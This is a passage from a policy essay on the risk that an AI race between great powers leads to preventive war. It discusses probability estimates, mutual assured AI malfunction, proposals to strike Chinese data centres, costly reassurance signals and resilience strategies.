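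Countries other than China might also attack. Some smaller powers have nuclear weapons and could threaten to use them against a superpower that was racing ahead in AI. The modelling paper describes such threats as very shaky, because nobody would know exactly what would trigger them and the country making them would have no milder step to take first. A country that still expects to catch up has something to lose by fighting. Russia has a huge arsenal and little hope of competing in AI, so it may have more reason to attack than China does, according to IAPS.

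### How one estimate reaches 25%

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, has published some of the most explicit probabilities. He examined a proposal that rivals should deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects, and divided the argument for it into three claims, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
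| China then acts, and its attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that such pressure slows AI development by at least six months. This is not the chance of a war or a missile strike, because "acting" includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut cables. Delaney thinks these are much more likely than missiles or nuclear weapons. The three figures also leave out the chance that the United States gets close to superintelligence.

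By Delaney's definition, the six-month delay already happens if the second claim is true. The chance of such a delay is therefore 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, and 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then backs down. That leaves 17% for the case in which China does serious damage and the United States does not back down, which is where a large war is most likely to start. The next table shows how all three results change when one of Delaney's figures changes.

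| Figures used | China causes a six-month delay | It does, and the United States backs down | It does, and the United States does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's own | 42% | 25% | 17% |
| China expects to lose its power: 40% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
| China expects to lose its power: 10% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| China acts: 30% | 21% | 13% | 8% |
| The United States backs down: 30% | 42% | 13% | 29% |
| The United States backs down: 90% | 42% | 38% | 4% |

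The headline figure is 13% both when China seldom acts and when the United States seldom backs down, but the chance of the dangerous outcome is 8% in the first case and 29% in the second. The last column is therefore a better guide to the risk of war than the 25%. Each row also changes only one figure, although Delaney notes that China would be less likely to act if it expected the United States to escalate.

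The row with 10% is plausible. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney gave a country with sole possession of superintelligence a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had spent some time on the question replied that he put the chance below 10%, and that most governments would probably be sceptical too. If China's leaders agreed with this reader, Delaney's method would give about 4% instead of 25%.

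The 60% estimate that China would act looks high if it mainly reflects cyberattacks. A single cyberattack would probably cause a delay of less than six months, so China would need a long campaign of hacking and sabotage. Missiles could do more damage, but Delaney points out that China does not seem to have a long-range missile that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear. An American president might mistake a conventional strike on a data centre for the start of a nuclear war. Delaney thinks such attacks would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

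Delaney also treats the three claims as largely independent when he multiplies their chances. He wouldn't need to if each figure took the earlier claims as given, but it is easy to forget this and estimate each claim separately, which can make the product too low. Suppose there is an even chance that both governments are badly frightened of superintelligence or that neither is. If they are frightened, the three claims have chances of 90%, 80% and 80%; if they are not, the chances are 50%, 40% and 40%. The averages are Delaney's 70%, 60% and 60%, but the chance that all three claims are true is 33%, higher than the 25% from multiplying the averages.

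### Reasons to expect restraint

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, are more doubtful that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Their main reasons are that politicians don't believe in superintelligence, that a rival's programme would be difficult to eliminate, and that both sides have nuclear weapons.

Some of these reasons will last longer than others. In five years, states will still have nuclear weapons and copies of a trained model will still be easy to hide, but disbelief in an intelligence explosion could disappear much sooner. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of one are arguably visible already in the work that AI coding agents do for AI laboratories, and they consider war much more plausible if a rival's explosion becomes evident. Disbelief is also poor protection, because they expect the same complacency to make states underestimate the danger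 of losing control of AI.

They also describe a route to war that does not require anyone to plan a preventive attack. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. An AI race would add to the tension and make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. Historians might argue for decades about how much AI contributed, as they still do about Russia's growth and the war of 1914. Delaney's estimate counts such a war only if the war also delays American AI.

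Agreement between these writers is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who share a theory and comment on one another's drafts can easily share a mistake. Rendall and colleagues cite Burdette and Demelash, and an earlier article that Delaney co-wrote, for the view that a nuclear power would hardly go to war over a rival's AI. Burdette and Demelash draw on Fearon and on Debs and Monteiro, and Delaney also builds on Fearon. Delaney thanks Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, Tom Davidson of Forethought, and Patell and Guest, who modelled B's decision as a game, for help with his estimate. The writers' disagreements are more informative, and most of them depend on whether a software lead would bring decisive military power and whether leaders would believe that it could.

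### Before the lead or during the lag

Most of this work is about attacks meant to stop a rival from creating AGI or superintelligence. The danger in the conversion lag comes later, when A already has the models but not yet the weapons. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an abstract of a separate paper on preventive attacks, treats the time before and after AGI arrives as a single dangerous transition. According to the abstract, uncertainty could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they don't know how large or near the danger is.

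The other studies do not isolate the lag between a software lead and usable military power either. Burdette and Demelash distinguish between preventing a monopoly and preserving one, but in the second case the attacker is the leader. Two Moonshots ends when a company announces that it has AGI. Kreps, in the Perry World House collection, places much of the risk in the long, uncertain period before anyone has AGI.

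Delaney comes closest to stating the condition that the lag must be of middling length. He argues that if AI improves too fast, China may be taken by surprise, and if it improves too slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. Improvement over months or years would give China both a reason to act and the time to do so. But Delaney is describing how fast AI improves, and A's factories could take years longer.

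An attack on data centres achieves the most before A has finished training its most important model. If these were B's main targets, its best opportunity could come before the lag begins, and the scenarios that place the crisis then may be right. B could wait until shortly before A's new weapons arrived if it hoped instead to defeat A's armed forces.

A fairly inexpensive game could test this. In every pair of teams, one would start with the same software lead over the other, but the organisers would tell some pairs that the leader's new weapons were one year away and others three or seven years. Each year the lagging team would choose whether to wait, negotiate, steal, sabotage or strike. The players still wouldn't be heads of government, but the timing of their attacks would show whether people in B's position react to the lead itself or to the weapons it is expected to produce.

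## Proposals for reducing the danger: threats, reassurance and resilience

B's decision to attack depends on how much it fears A's future strength, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much B would lose by attacking. A proposal for keeping the peace has to change at least one of these. Most published proposals address the period before AGI or superintelligence, so some that might work then would do little in the years when A has the models but is still building the weapons.

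### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

The best-known proposal is "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, if a state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. A state that expects this should be deterred from trying.

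B would escalate in steps, beginning by spying on A's projects. It could then secretly spoil a training run, openly hack a data centre's power or cooling, bomb the building, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and no superpower would accept a large disadvantage. The projects are indeed vulnerable, but no laboratory is publicly known to have given one up for fear of sabotage.

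Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, propose making these threats more orderly. Governments would tell one another which AI projects they would attack and how far they would go, let inspectors into data centres, and avoid protecting their own projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. B would then have less to fear, because it could still stop A. This resembles the peaceful case in Debs and Monteiro's model, where A does not start a project that B can see and would attack.

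Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that the threat might not deter A, because A would lose about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 10 to A, and a sabotaged project leaves A no worse off than if it had never started. A should go ahead even if B has a 90% chance of stopping it. If A has to spend 2 on the project and its protection, it should give up only when B's chance is above 80%. The threat works much better as part of a bargain. If B also offers A something worth 3 for giving up, A should accept once B's chance is above 50%.

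Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if A went ahead. A would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid the worst attacks. If A refused all talks and inspections, B would at least know what kind of rival it faced.

### Red lines, visibility and escalation

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because each side knows that it will respond to a nuclear attack. AI research has no trigger that obvious. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a red line, and instead suggest "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They add that a threat can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical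 infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

But everybody would notice a national blackout, whereas a laboratory can approach recursion gradually. If AI does 95% of the research and people approve the results, B has to decide whether A has crossed the line. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines what MAIM would need to work as deterrence. It starts from an earlier proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which countries would agree to stop frontier AI development and be willing to bomb a data centre used to break the agreement. Both that proposal and MAIM assume that others can detect dangerous progress and stop it in time, but MAIM in its simplest form has no treaty to define a violation.

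There may also be too little time to respond. David Abecassis has argued that recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months or years. In the opening example, A's models take over most of the research in January and are better than any human design team by June. If B needs a month to notice, two to decide and one to prepare, it can act in May, with one month to spare. By then A will have done research that would have taken about four years at the old pace. B would be under pressure to act on early and unreliable reports.

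Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence could cause a premature attack. Hendrycks and Khoja agree but say the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are probably right that intelligence agencies will spy on AI projects and prepare to disrupt them whatever anyone proposes. But declaring a red line in public adds to the danger, because a government that has promised to act loses credibility if it waits for better evidence.

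Michael Mazarr of RAND raises further objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the most severe threats are not believable. He also quotes his earlier warning, written with Rehman and Mueller, of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

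MAIM's defenders can answer that small, secret acts of sabotage might be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja say these would deter A even if it never learned who was responsible. They also say early sabotage would show A that it had crossed a line, which is hard to do secretly. If A mistakes the damage for a technical fault, it will miss the warning, and B may feel it has to do something more obvious.

In September 2025 they compared MAIM to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is now less encouraging, because the United States and Israel attacked Iran again within a year. Unlike China, Iran also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

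MAIM would be least effective during the conversion lag, when A has already trained its models and copies would survive the loss of a data centre. B could still slow A's weapons design, but to stop the weapons it would have to threaten factories or satellites. Red lines would be clearer for these targets. For example, a limit of 1,000 interceptors in orbit would be much easier to check than a limit on how much research AI may do. But attacking factories or satellites would look much more like the start of an ordinary war than attacking a data centre.

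### The CNAS paper and the headlines about bombing

The United States could also find itself in B's position. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (27 August 2026), Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to convert it into wealth, power and influence, which could prove unworkable in some cases. He also thinks that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does Silicon Valley's.

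Stokes divides the competition into four phases: both states are seeking AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it alone, and both have it. The conversion lag would fall mostly in the third phase, for which he advises preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. For the second phase, he recommends "a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene". He also recommends talks with China about AGI and better ways to track AI progress.

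The paper also discusses military strikes on Chinese data centres as a possible intervention. Stokes calls them the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. He is less worried about hacking, which he thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*).

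*US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), a South China Morning Post story carried by The Star, reports that Stokes went a little further at an online event on 3 September. He said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. He was asking for preparation, not an attack, but headlines overstated his position. A week later, the headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented bombing as his advice.

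William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, told the South China Morning Post that striking data centres over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness". The Chinese news site Guancha echoed the phrase in the headline of an article on China.com, *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心*. The article accused the think tank of using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. It acknowledged that a think-tank report is not a US government decision, but said that such public talk poisons the atmosphere.

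Hu Xijin, a former chief editor of the state-run Global Times, responded that China would retaliate beyond the Asia-Pacific and fire missiles at the American mainland if the United States struck Chinese data centres, the Taiwanese channel SET News (三立新聞網) reported in *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*. Hu is retired and does not speak for the government, but his threat is still a reasonable guide to the risk.

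The exercise that Stokes recommends could make an attack less likely if it showed American officials how little a strike would achieve and how serious the consequences might be. It could also do harm before anyone acted on it, because Chinese leaders might see the planning as a sign of what the United States intends and start hiding their computers.

### Promises of restraint

Patell and Guest try to reduce B's fear instead. Under their strategy of restraint, the United States would keep developing AI but would show that it would not threaten other countries' survival, even if its AI made that easy. They argue only that this option deserves to be weighed against the others. Restraint is meant to benefit the United States itself, since a preventive war would probably do the country great harm even if it won. They cite the precedent of the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed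 its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war.

A simple promise runs into the commitment problem, so one alternative is to use costly signals, which are actions or pledges that involve some sacrifice or penalty for the sender. These come in four kinds, illustrated here with invented examples.

| Kind of signal | When A pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A scraps a missile programme |
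| Instalment cost | Regularly, whatever it does later | A pays every year for foreign inspectors |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it can recover the money by keeping its word | A leaves a deposit with a neutral state |
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its word | A's president makes a public pledge |

In their game, only a cost that depends on what A does later can reassure B, but any fixed penalty looks smaller when a large shift in power is coming. Suppose A produces $30 trillion a year and would lose $1 trillion if it broke its word. That loss is about 3% of A's annual output today, but would be about 0.1% after its economy doubled five times.

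Concern for its reputation may not be enough to make A keep its promises either. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States benefited. Other governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but A might no longer need their cooperation. A president's pledge is also weak evidence of what the next president will do.

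The other approach, called a foreclosure guarantee, is an action that makes it very hard or impossible for A to threaten B's survival. For example, A might help B build submarines that A could not find. B would then not have to trust A's next president. But the guarantee has to hold against weapons that A's models have not yet designed. If A later learned to find the submarines, B would lose its protection, possibly without knowing it. The bigger the expected advance in technology, the less B can rely on such a guarantee.

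The conversion lag makes some promises easier to believe. If A agreed not to build a large missile shield in space, B could watch for launches and would have years to respond before a violation became dangerous. By the earlier estimate, A would not have 100,000 interceptors until the eighth year, even if it doubled production annually. B would have no such warning if A broke a promise not to use hidden access to B's networks.

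### Testing one measure: a rule in the model

Patell and Guest propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specs, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. A model might then refuse to plan an invasion of B or an attack on B's nuclear weapons. The rule would cost little and could take effect within months, long before A's new weapons arrived.

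B would first want to check that A's armed forces used a model with this rule. It could test the public version, but not one on a classified network. The Pentagon, which wants contracts that allow "any lawful use", would probably demand a version without the rule.

A could also remove the rule quickly. Retraining a model to drop one restriction takes far less work than training the original model, and B could not see it happen. A future government of A that wanted to dominate B would therefore gain the weapons over several years and remove the rule shortly before using them. Outside inspectors could make this harder if A let them test its military models regularly, but A would be reluctant to show a rival how those models work.

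The rule would also fail to cover much of what B fears. A model that refused to plan a disarming strike might still design better interceptors and help run the factories that make them, because interceptors are defensive. But a large enough missile shield could remove B's ability to retaliate. A rule strict enough to forbid such work would stop A from defending itself, so A would be unlikely to accept it.

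Even so, a weak reassurance can matter if B is close to attacking. In Patell and Guest's game, if domination would be four times as bad for B as war, B attacks when it thinks the chance of domination is above 25%. If B currently puts that chance at 30%, it has to believe that the rule cuts it by about a sixth. If B puts it at 60%, it has to believe that the rule cuts it by more than half, which seems far too much to expect of a rule A could delete in secret.

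### Making an attack or a breakthrough survivable

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM that he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". In contrast to MAIM's threat of attack, the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also gather better intelligence about the other's progress, keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society for AI-related dangers. This preparation is the centre of the plan and includes scattering, hiding and defending AI infrastructure, strengthening cybersecurity, and improving disaster recovery.

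The plan rests on his view that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields. Many gains would take years to matter, because people have to confirm discoveries and factories have to make the products. The production records support him on hardware. If he is right, B's position would worsen slowly, which leaves the most room for a peaceful deal. But he accepts that a single great breakthrough could change leaders' calculations. Software could matter soonest in hacking and code-breaking.

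A would give up little by promising not to attack, because a rising state usually prefers to wait. The same promise would be much harder for B to keep, because B would be more tempted to attack as A's new weapons came closer. The promise might still help in a crisis by making clear that sabotage was unacceptable, so that B did not misjudge how much A would tolerate.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on Cold War nuclear strategy, in which to "ride out" an attack means to survive it and still be able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster however the race to AGI turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

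Resilience helps A whether it leads or trails. It makes an attack by B less likely to succeed if A is ahead, and good countermeasures give A less reason to attack in panic if it falls behind. B could also make itself more resilient by hiding more of its nuclear missiles and improving its own networks, without having to trust A's promises.

The main difficulty is timing, because a crash programme to bury A's data centres could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. In the earlier bargaining example, B attacks at once if it expects its chance of victory to fall from 50% to below about 43% within a year. If A gave B the whole stake each year to keep it from attacking, A could safely reduce B's chance to about 43% after one year, 36% after two, 28% after three and 19% after four. At 19%, an attack would no longer be worth more to B than peace, even in the last year before A's new weapons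 arrived.

A can put some protections in place before B has time to react. It can copy its models to distant sites within hours or days and repair known flaws in its networks. Burying data centres or adding spare power would take much longer and would be visible to B.

### How the proposals compare

The table takes B as the state that might attack. In the case of the CNAS exercise, that state is the United States.

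| Proposal | B's fear of the future | B's chance of success | B's cost of attacking | Main way it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual assured AI malfunction | Falls, if B trusts its ability to stop A | Stays high on purpose | Falls for small attacks, if other states come to accept them | A false alarm starts a series of attacks that grows into war |
| CNAS planning exercise | Hardly changes | Becomes clearer to B's officials | Becomes clearer too | China takes the planning as a threat and hides its projects |
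| Demonstrating restraint | Falls, if B believes A | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | A later government breaks the promise |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Falls, if B can keep up | Falls | Rises, if A can still retaliate | Hidden computers make B more suspicious |
| AGI Rideout | Falls, if B builds countermeasures too | Falls | Rises, if A can still retaliate | B attacks before A has finished protecting itself |

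A could combine restraint with resilience, but it can't fully adopt both MAIM and AGI Rideout, because MAIM requires A's AI projects to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. This is a serious argument against hardening data centres while B has no other protection, but a much weaker one if B is confident that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. A would therefore do better to harden its data centres and avoid undermining B's nuclear deterrent, for instance by accepting a verifiable limit on space-based missile interceptors.
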